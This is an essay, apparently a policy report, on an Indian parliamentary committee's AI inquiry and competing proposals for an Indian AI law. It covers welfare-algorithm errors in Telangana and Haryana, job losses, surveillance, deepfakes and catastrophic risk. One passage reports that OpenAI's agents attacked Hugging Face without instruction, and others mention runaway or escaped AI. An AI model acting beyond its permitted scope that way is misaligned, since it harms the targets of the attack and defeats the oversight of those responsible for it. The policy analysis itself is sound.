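### Ministries that disagreed with each other

The evidence on jobs was contradictory. The Department of Legal Affairs warned that automation threatened routine and low-skilled work and could widen inequality without enough retraining. The Tourism Ministry expected AI to have minimal effect on employment in its sector. When members asked how many jobs would be lost and whether tour guides would become redundant, the ministry said that it did not foresee a net loss but had yet to assess possible losses, so the basis for its forecast is unclear.

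The same ministry's secretary, its most senior civil servant, had given the committee its most dramatic account of advanced AI while introducing plans for a website to help foreign tourists arrange their trips. He said that six language models now knew more than all 8 billion people and that an ordinary computer would have the power of every human brain combined by 2048. He called the future both inspiring and "extremely scary", but nobody appears to have asked him what scared him.

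Members of Parliament asked the Home Ministry about AI's effect on learning. The ministry replied that AI can adapt lessons to each pupil and correct mistakes immediately, but that learners who rely on it may never develop deep reasoning, or may think they understand a subject when they have only read a summary.

Officials also differed over whether India needed new rules. MeitY told the committee that the Information Technology Act applied to AI as to any other technology. The Home Ministry said that "necessary regulatory frameworks also need to be enacted" for the safe and ethical use of AI, and suggested mandatory guidelines. This disagreement deserves more attention than it has had, because the Home Ministry deals with the frauds and deepfakes that MeitY was confident existing law could handle.

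MeitY said it approached AI through "the prism of 'user harm or derived user harm'". The phrase is a poor fit for many of the people AI harms, because they aren't its users. When software rejects a job applicant, the user is the employer. The man in Kolkata never used the tool that copied his acquaintance's voice, and the graduates whom the company in Bengaluru didn't hire have no connection with its AI. "Derived" harm might cover some of these people, but MeitY didn't explain how far the term extends.

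The committee seems to have left at least one contradiction unresolved. ThePrint quotes the Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering, as telling members that it used no AI tools in those investigations. But according to the minutes of the January 2026 session, the Directorate's representatives said AI helped it investigate cases faster and uncover hidden connections. The Directorate may use AI only in other kinds of cases, but the committee should have asked it to explain the difference.

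### Sorting the recommendations

The recommendations are in Part II, which begins on page 201 and has 29 numbered paragraphs. In many of them, the committee asks for very little. In twelve it asks a ministry to keep it informed, and in thirteen it expresses a hope (one does both). On a rough count, a third would do something to limit harm from AI. Most of the rest call for more computing power and data, or for the government to use AI more, often to catch criminals.

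The table sorts the main recommendations on harm, and the placements are judgements. The last column lists matters raised during the inquiry that no recommendation addresses.

| Kind of harm | What the committee recommended | Raised but left out |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Bring in deepfake rules quickly; open a centre to help platforms block child-abuse material and intimate images shared without consent; explore a comprehensive law against misuse of AI; explore age limits on some platforms | Police risk scores; the collection of personal details from social media |
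| Slow social effects | Report on training for tourist guides; carry out the Delhi summit's outcomes, which include voluntary principles on reskilling | An estimate of job losses; AI's effects on learning |
| Severe future risks | Explain how to deal with the problems of autonomous weapons; bring cybersecurity rules for the power sector into force | Biological weapons |

No recommendation mentions loss of control, extinction or any other catastrophe caused by AI, although the chair raised the subject in the first hour of the inquiry. The committee referred to "broader macro risks" in an introductory paragraph but did not say what they were.

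The committee's recommendations also did little to address slow social effects. It urged the government to encourage AI courses starting in the lower classes of school and to fund fellowships in every university. Those measures would help some young people work in AI, but they wouldn't do much for a pupil who has stopped thinking through problems because a chatbot solves them. The courses might make this worse if they consist of using the chatbot.

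The *Standing Committee Report Summary* from PRS Legislative Research, a non-profit group that explains Parliament's work, gives a similar picture. The risks it lists are deepfakes, cyber threats, surveillance and financial fraud. It leaves out the autonomous weapons and the police scores.

### A rule for power stations

The most useful recommendation against a severe future risk concerns cybersecurity in the power sector and doesn't mention AI as the danger. Power companies have had cybersecurity guidelines since 2021, and the Central Electricity Authority was turning them into binding regulations. The draft would require companies to report incidents, test their systems for weaknesses and install security updates. Control of equipment such as solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels for the grid, would have to stay inside India. The committee hoped the regulations would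 be in place as soon as possible.

This would help in the hypothetical case in which hackers get into an electricity company's controllers, if the final text requires companies to report near misses. Members who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is could all vote for such a rule, because ordinary criminals attack power companies too.

The committee missed a similar opportunity on fraud. When asked how banks could stop a theft before the money leaves the account, the Home Ministry suggested warning customers who are about to pay someone new, delaying transfers that are unusually large for that customer, and checking the recipient against a list of suspect accounts. These measures would have given the man in Kolkata time to call his acquaintance back. In Part II, the committee asks for an update on a planned app for reporting cybercrime, which helps after the theft, but doesn't address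 the warnings or delays.

### Late on deepfakes, narrow on the law

The committee urged MeitY to speed up its draft rules on deepfakes, but the final rules had taken effect on 20 February, more than five weeks before the committee presented its report. This recommendation seems to have relied on what officials had told members earlier, although other paragraphs include news from the Delhi summit in February. Because the subject changes so quickly, a series of short reports might have served Parliament better than one that took fifteen months.

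The committee also hoped that Parliament would soon pass the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the Information Technology Act of 2000. The Home Ministry had said only that the new Act was "under formulation", so members had no bill to debate.

In the last numbered paragraph, the committee observed that several countries had enacted binding laws against the misuse of AI, and urged the government to "explore the possibility" of a comprehensive one for India. It gave financial fraud, intimidation and deepfakes as reasons, and singled out women and children as needing protection.

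Under the usual deadline, the government had until the end of June to respond. Vaishnaw called for a new law within that time, but the request was only to explore a possibility, which he could have done without changing his mind.

Even a comprehensive law against misuse would leave out a great deal, because misuse requires someone who uses AI to do wrong. A police officer who trusts a mistaken risk score isn't misusing the software, and neither is a company that hires fewer beginners because its AI writes good code. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July without anyone telling them to. The committee had reported four months earlier and couldn't have known about the attack, but members who want the planned law to cover such attacks will have to ask for more than their committee did.

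## How Indian critics, researchers and companies disagree

People outside government also disagree about what India's planned AI law should cover. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) examined what government, industry and civil society thought about new rules. Since MeitY announced in July 2026 that it would start drafting, the argument has been shifting to what the rules should say. Some critics want to begin with the harm that the state's own software does to poor people. Others worry most about jobs and schooling, about catastrophe, or about India missing the benefits of AI and depending on foreign companies for it. Many writers hold more than one of these views.

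### A wrong match in Telangana

*From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) begins its case for an Indian AI act with Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. Her family lost its subsidised food because a state computer system wrongly listed her late husband, Syed Ali, as a car owner. He had been a rickshaw puller, and the car belonged to another man, Syed Hyder Ali. Al Jazeera uncovered the mistake in 2024.

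The southern state of Telangana started the system, Samagra Vedika, in 2016. It combines records on pensions, land, electricity, vehicles and much else to judge who qualifies for a benefit. Departments spell names differently, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) describes how such software works. It first cleans the records and discards pairs that can't match. Then it scores the remaining pairs on how similar their names, addresses and birth dates are, and a machine-learning model classifies each pair as a match or not. Finally, it groups the matching records into one profile per person. A mistake at the scoring stage can add another person's car to a rickshaw puller's profile.

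Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards after a central government directive in 2016, according to the Supreme Court of India's order in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022). Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reported that the state relied on a computer algorithm and 17 criteria. Some of the households were presumably ineligible, but the petitioner, S. Q. Masood of the Hyderabad charity ASEEM, complained that the state had given none of them a hearing. The state's High Court dismissed the petition in 2021. In April 2022, the Supreme Court ordered Telangana to check every cancelled card in the field (Chowdhury, 2022, *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'*).

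Masood said in January 2024 that the state had admitted to the court deleting 2 million cards, and that 1 million people had since reapplied. Reapplying doesn't prove that someone is eligible, so the number of wrongful cancellations is still unclear. In July 2026 ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital-rights group in Delhi, were still asking Telangana to carry out the court's order.

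Jayesh Ranjan, a senior Telangana official, defended the algorithm in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). He said it filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% earlier. He added that officials personally checked cases where it had overlooked a genuine applicant, and that Al Jazeera had highlighted only one such case. Masood replied that three other people had gone to the High Court.

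The official's 95% figure may be right, but it measures only the share of false applications the software catches. Suppose a state receives 1 million applications, of which 200,000 are false. Software that catches 95% of the false ones stops 190,000. If it also rejects 4% of the 800,000 genuine ones, 32,000 families lose food they are entitled to.

Outsiders couldn't measure the second error rate. Amnesty tried to audit the software but couldn't get access. Posidex Technologies owns the software, and Amnesty says public agencies have used the company's ownership as an excuse to refuse requests under India's right-to-information law. Posidex had not answered Amnesty's letter by the time of publication.

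Haryana, a northern state with a similar family database, has published more useful figures. The chief minister told the Haryana Assembly (2023) that between the start of 2022 and 18 February 2023 the state stopped 104,655 pensions because of information in the database, and restored 67,614 of them (65%) after checking again. The state also withdrew ration cards from 960,235 families in December 2022, according to the Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023). The Tribune described Bala Devi, whom the database listed as dead. She had submitted two affidavits saying that she was alive, but she still had no pension when she appeared before officials in person.

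Haryana's government replied that the information came from the beneficiaries themselves. In February 2026 its chief minister called the opposition's pension claims baseless and said the system had "stopped the loot" of earlier years (Rediff's *Haryana CM Saini Denies Opposition's Pension Cancellation Claims* (2026)). Fraud is a real problem, and the old in-person checks were also open to corruption. The 37,041 pensions that Haryana did not restore may have been going to people who didn't qualify.

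This is a good argument for using computers to find suspicious claims, but it only weakly supports stopping payments before anyone checks. If each pension was worth ₹2,500 a month, paying those 37,041 people for one more month while officials checked would have cost about ₹93 million. The other 67,614 people would have kept their income during the checks.

### The state as a source of harm

*AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and Internet Freedom Foundation, makes the fullest Indian case for putting present harms first. It came out just before the Delhi summit, and much of it is about how governments use AI. Delhi's police acquired facial recognition to find missing children, and a newspaper later found that the police also held photographs of "habitual protesters". Maharashtra announced a tool to identify suspected illegal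 immigrants from Bangladesh by their speech. The state's chief minister said the tool was 60% accurate and would reach 100% within months. Random guessing would be 50% accurate on a test with equal numbers of Bangladeshi immigrants and Indian citizens. Many Indian citizens also speak the same Bengali dialects as people across the border.

The two organisations want India to ban predictive policing, which would include the risk scores that the Home Ministry described to Parliament, and facial recognition for mass surveillance. Supporters usually reply that such tools catch criminals and find lost children. A ban on mass surveillance would still let police search for a particular missing child, which the European law allows with prior authorisation. A city camera network installed to protect women from harassment, like Lucknow's, is a harder case because it has to monitor everyone to work.

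Some of the worst failures involve little or no AI. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes a rural jobs scheme whose attendance app requires workers to upload two photographs a day or lose that day's pay. When a researcher at LibTech India, a group that studies welfare technology, asked for the pilot study, officials replied that there hadn't been one, then ran a pilot at a single worksite. In the same scheme, a one-letter difference in a worker's name between two documents can delay wages. An Indian law that copied Europe's definition of AI would probably cover neither problem, while Colorado's broader definition of automated decisions comes closer to covering them.

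### Jobs, schooling and thin evidence

Sushant Kumar, who teaches public policy at O.P. Jindal Global University, thinks fear of extinction and excitement about AI are both hype. In Policy Circle's *AI hype risks misguided policy choices for India*, he asks policymakers to focus on job losses, students' declining ability to read and write, and the water and electricity that data centres use. He cites a survey by the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, according to which 68% of white-collar jobs are under threat of automation within five years. India needs about 8 million new jobs a year, so he wants rules that make companies set a limit on how much they automate.

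Sushant Kumar rightly says that a program that passes a bar exam can't replace a lawyer, because the job involves much more than the exam. The 68% survey figure needs the same caution, especially in an article against hype, because a survey can measure fears about automation but not how many jobs companies will cut.

The newest figures measure how much people use AI, not how many jobs it has removed. In June, *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) reported that 41% of Indian workers used AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. Those workers may be getting more done, or their employers may need fewer of them, or both.

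Companies' explanations for job cuts don't settle whether AI is responsible. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest information technology (IT) services company, said in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive blamed mismatched skills and denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason. But a company that sells AI services might not want its customers or staff to think AI caused the cuts.

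This evidence gives reason to suspect that AI is reducing some hiring in India, but it doesn't show how much. Weak demand from American clients would also lead software companies to hire fewer graduates. A labour ministry could begin to separate the causes by comparing kinds of work. If graduate hiring fell 30% for tasks that AI does well and 20% for tasks in the same companies that it does badly, AI might explain about 10 of the 30 percentage points, since weak demand would affect both. This estimate is rough, because clients may have cut back more on one kind of work for other reasons.

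The national scale of these job losses is easy to exaggerate. India's technology industry employs around 6 million people, roughly 1% of the country's workers. Losing a tenth of those jobs would mean 600,000 fewer, slightly less than the number India needs to create every month by Sushant Kumar's figure. But these jobs pay unusually well, and families borrow heavily for the degrees that lead to them.

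A limit on automation would be hard to write and could backfire. Indian IT companies sell most of their services abroad, and clients could take their contracts elsewhere if the limit forced Indian suppliers to use more people than their rivals. Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, also wants the law to protect workers and recommends studying the EU and South Korea. Both regulate AI in hiring, which would help an applicant whom software unfairly rejects but not a graduate whose job no longer exists.

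Sushant Kumar has seen students submit papers that cite invented books, but he worries more that they are losing the ability to think and write without help. He relies on his own classes and a June 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with only 54 participants. Vipra (2024) argues in *What Would a People-centred AI Policy for India Look Like?* that the trouble in education started before AI, as education companies profited from anxious parents while the government underfunded public schools. If that's right, a rule about chatbots would leave most of the inequality in place.

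### Catastrophe as an Indian problem

In 2023 Aditya Sinha of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council, giving his personal views, wrote in The Hindu that the world should prepare for long-term risks as well as immediate ones. He worried about AI systems that run water and electricity supplies, about a "runaway AI" that might alter the chemicals in drinking water, and about machines that improve themselves until they far surpass people. Countries that take safety seriously might fall behind those that don't, so he wanted international agreements like the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

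Sinha also criticised European lawmakers for tying risk to AI's field of use, because some dangers don't depend on the field. The final European law partly addressed this criticism by adding duties for powerful general-purpose models.

The columnist Ajay Kumar made a similar argument three years later in Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026). His example is a customer-service system that gains the ability to find and correct a company's errors by itself. Its official use hasn't changed, but it can now do much more damage. He proposes capability thresholds, with stricter testing and oversight each time a system passes one. He compares them to biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take more precautions with more dangerous germs. The comparison is useful but limited, because biologists usually know which germ they are handling, while developers often find out what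 a model can do only after they release it.

Security-minded writers have proposed other steps. NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit* calls for a debate in Parliament to define a long-term national position on AI. Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit* proposes that India rally poorer countries behind a three-tier "AI of Humanity Agreement" to restrain the pursuit of AGI. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* argued that Indian legislation could help shape AI safety worldwide, benefit India and set an example for emerging economies. Two weeks later, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* warned that if India waited, other countries would define safety for the developing world. India already has a safety institute, but it can't require developers to hand over a model.

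Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) argued that because India isn't pushing the AI frontier, spreading AI more widely and managing the consequences is a more immediate concern. This is a sound reason for India not to build its policy around slowing its own laboratories, but a weaker reason to ignore attacks by people who use other countries' models, since attackers can reach an Indian power company from anywhere.

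### Missing out, or depending on others

In *India's AI Moment*, Khushbu Jain (2026) admires the instinct to "let AI breathe" in a country that doesn't want to miss another wave of technology. She asks for light guardrails but would require visible labels and hidden watermarks on realistic synthetic media. People who put development first have a serious moral argument. If a cheap program can find tuberculosis in a village with no doctor, a rule that keeps it out also harms people, and that harm never appears in a complaint.

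This position is also about dependence. Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026) argues for a policy that keeps India from becoming dependent on others and leaves it some control over AI. In June, for example, US export controls cut Indian businesses off from Anthropic's newest model. Yadav still doesn't think India should build a rival, because it has too little computing power and no advanced chip industry, and trying to catch up would divert money from what it does well.

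These two aims can conflict, because using the best foreign models everywhere is the fastest way to get the benefits of AI but also makes a country dependent on those models.

Vipra was sceptical of the whole programme in 2024 and doubted that generative AI was useful enough to justify large public investment in computing. Vipra cited a survey in six other countries that found very few people used it regularly. That doubt looks much weaker now that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost daily. Vipra's more durable objection was that farmers' distress comes from prices, debt and disputed land records, which a government that starts with the technology may never address.

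Companies have influenced this debate mostly by resisting particular rules. Their objections helped end MeitY's short-lived permission rule of March 2024, and the industry association Nasscom has preferred to write voluntary guidelines. Critics doubt that these work. Tech Policy Press' *What it will take for India's new AI governance guidelines to work* cites an assessment of the promises American companies made to the White House in 2023. The assessment found more testing and watermarking but little progress on consumer protection or the use of personal data without consent.

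Some businesses might benefit from stricter rules. A start-up that builds on a foreign model might welcome a law that gave it some warning before it lost access. DQIndia's *India can export AI trust as a service* suggests that India could become the world's auditor of AI. Auditors would probably get more work if the law required audits.

### What a buyer of AI can change

Much of the disagreement about severe risks is about bargaining power. Supporters of action point to the size of India's market, the largest for AI users and developers outside the United States and China. A speaker quoted in DQIndia said that when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced new data controls for users everywhere within a week. It took closer to four weeks, but the example still suggests that India has leverage, since Italy has fewer people than several Indian states.

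The Italian example shows that a medium-sized country can get a company to add a privacy setting, which costs the company little. Delaying a more powerful model would cost far more, and OpenAI might prefer to leave if a country demanded it. The June cut-off also showed a limit to market power, because Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its Indian customers but its own government ordered the cut-off. DQIndia's *Sovereignty vs Safety* therefore proposes that India press developers together with other middle powers, so that leaving would cost the developers more.

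India can also reduce the damage from an AI-assisted attack without having a frontier laboratory or influencing developers abroad. Suppose there is a 2% chance in the next decade of such an attack on the power grid, and that it would cost ₹10 trillion. The expected loss is ₹200 billion. If spare equipment and faster security updates cut the damage by a quarter, the expected loss falls by ₹50 billion. No country can protect only itself from human extinction, so to reduce that risk India would have to rely on diplomacy and whatever influence its market gives it.

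Foreigners may also leave testing undone. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate and IFF cite an investigation that found widespread caste bias in OpenAI's GPT-5, a problem an American tester might not think to look for. A safeguard that works in English may fail in a language with little training data, whether someone is asking for a hateful video or for help with a cyberattack.

### Whether the state should obey the same rules

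Pattanaik mainly proposes that an Indian AI act should hold the state to the same standard as business. India's existing rules mostly target platforms and private companies. One ministry also issued them without a vote in Parliament, so it can reverse them just as easily.

This conflicts with Ajay Kumar's view that regulators should have delegated authority to act as soon as a new danger appears, as aviation authorities do when they find a fault in an aircraft. Parliament could satisfy both positions by writing the power into an act, limiting what it covers and requiring a vote to extend an emergency order beyond a few months.

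The state and companies need different penalties. Shareholders pay when a regulator fines a bank, but taxpayers pay when it fines a welfare department, and the department might find the money by cutting benefits. A better remedy would make the department repay what it owes people and stop using the system until it passes an audit. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate and IFF make a similar proposal, that communities should be able to demand the recall of an algorithm.

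Pattanaik writes that no law required an official to review Bismillah Bee's case. The Supreme Court seems to have thought that the state did have to verify before it cancelled, so the law may have offered more protection than Pattanaik suggests. But it lacked a protection that works without a lawyer. LiveLaw's *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance* proposes a right to human decision-making wherever an automated system seriously affects someone's life or livelihood, and notes that India's data protection act contains nothing comparable to the European right. However, officials in Hyderabad did handle the widow's case and relied on the system's result, so a right to a human decision would help little unless the human had to look at evidence from outside the computer.

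In *Automating Exclusion*, Kishwar and Goyal (2026) want the state to publish how often facial recognition blocks people from getting food rations, keep an offline way to collect them, and give excluded people a legal remedy before the technology becomes compulsory.

Telangana's chief minister ordered a "unified card" that would hold each resident's full welfare profile and use AI to eliminate the "human interface" in welfare, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026). The rights organisations IFF and ASEEM want the state to guarantee human review before it denies anyone a benefit. They also say officials have used the existing database to profile political figures, including the present chief minister when he was in opposition.

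### What delay costs

The groups mean different things by delay. People who put development first mean the months that a useful product waits for approval. For the families in Telangana, it is the years since the state cancelled their cards. Students choosing a degree have to guess what employers will want in four years, so a good study of hiring would be much more useful this year than in 2030. DQIndia expects that regulating after a major failure would cost far more than coordinating beforehand.

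To use invented numbers, suppose the tuberculosis program would find 1,000 cases a month that clinics now miss, and a safety check would take three months. The check would delay 3,000 diagnoses. Without it, a hidden fault would cause the program to miss 20,000 cases before anyone noticed. The check therefore does more good than harm only if the chance of such a fault is above 15%. A law could shorten the check for programs that have already passed one in a similar country, though a program trained on foreign patients might do worse on Indian ones.

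Many of the proposed duties wouldn't delay any product. A welfare department can publish its error rate while the system is running, and an electricity company can report an intrusion the same day. People who fear that regulation will slow India down have much less reason to oppose these duties than to oppose requiring a licence for every new model.

### Five versions of an Indian AI law

The last column of the table is a judgement about where each proposal would do least.

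| Starting point | What the law would require | Who would have to comply | Where it would do least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms: Center for the Study of Organized Hate and Internet Freedom Foundation | Audits, explanations, human reassessment; bans on predictive policing and mass facial recognition | State agencies and companies | Dangerous models that nobody has yet put to use |
| Slow social effects: Sushant Kumar in Policy Circle | A point at which companies stop automating | Employers | Welfare exclusion; cyberattacks |
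| Severe future risks: Ajay Kumar in Business Standard | Stricter tests and oversight as capability rises | Developers of advanced systems | Simple software that stops a pension |
| Development first: Khushbu Jain | Labels and watermarks on realistic synthetic media; few other burdens | Toolmakers and platforms | Most harms other than deepfakes |
| A risk-based act: Pattanaik | Risk categories adapted from Europe | The state and business alike | Job losses |

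Pattanaik's version comes closest to a law that several of these groups could support. Europe treats software that decides who gets welfare as high-risk, and copying that rule would help people like Bismillah Bee. The act's broader reach would stop a ministry from exempting its own systems. Its effect on the risk of an escaped agent would depend on whether India also copied Europe's separate duties for powerful models. Writers who put development first would probably accept strict rules for a pension database more readily than for a start-up.

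Pattanaik also wants India to learn from Europe's mistakes. One was writing duties for high-risk systems before the technical standards were ready. India could avoid this by starting with duties that need no technical standard, such as sending an official to visit a family before cancelling its ration card. In April 2022, the Supreme Court ordered Telangana to start checking cancelled cards through such visits.
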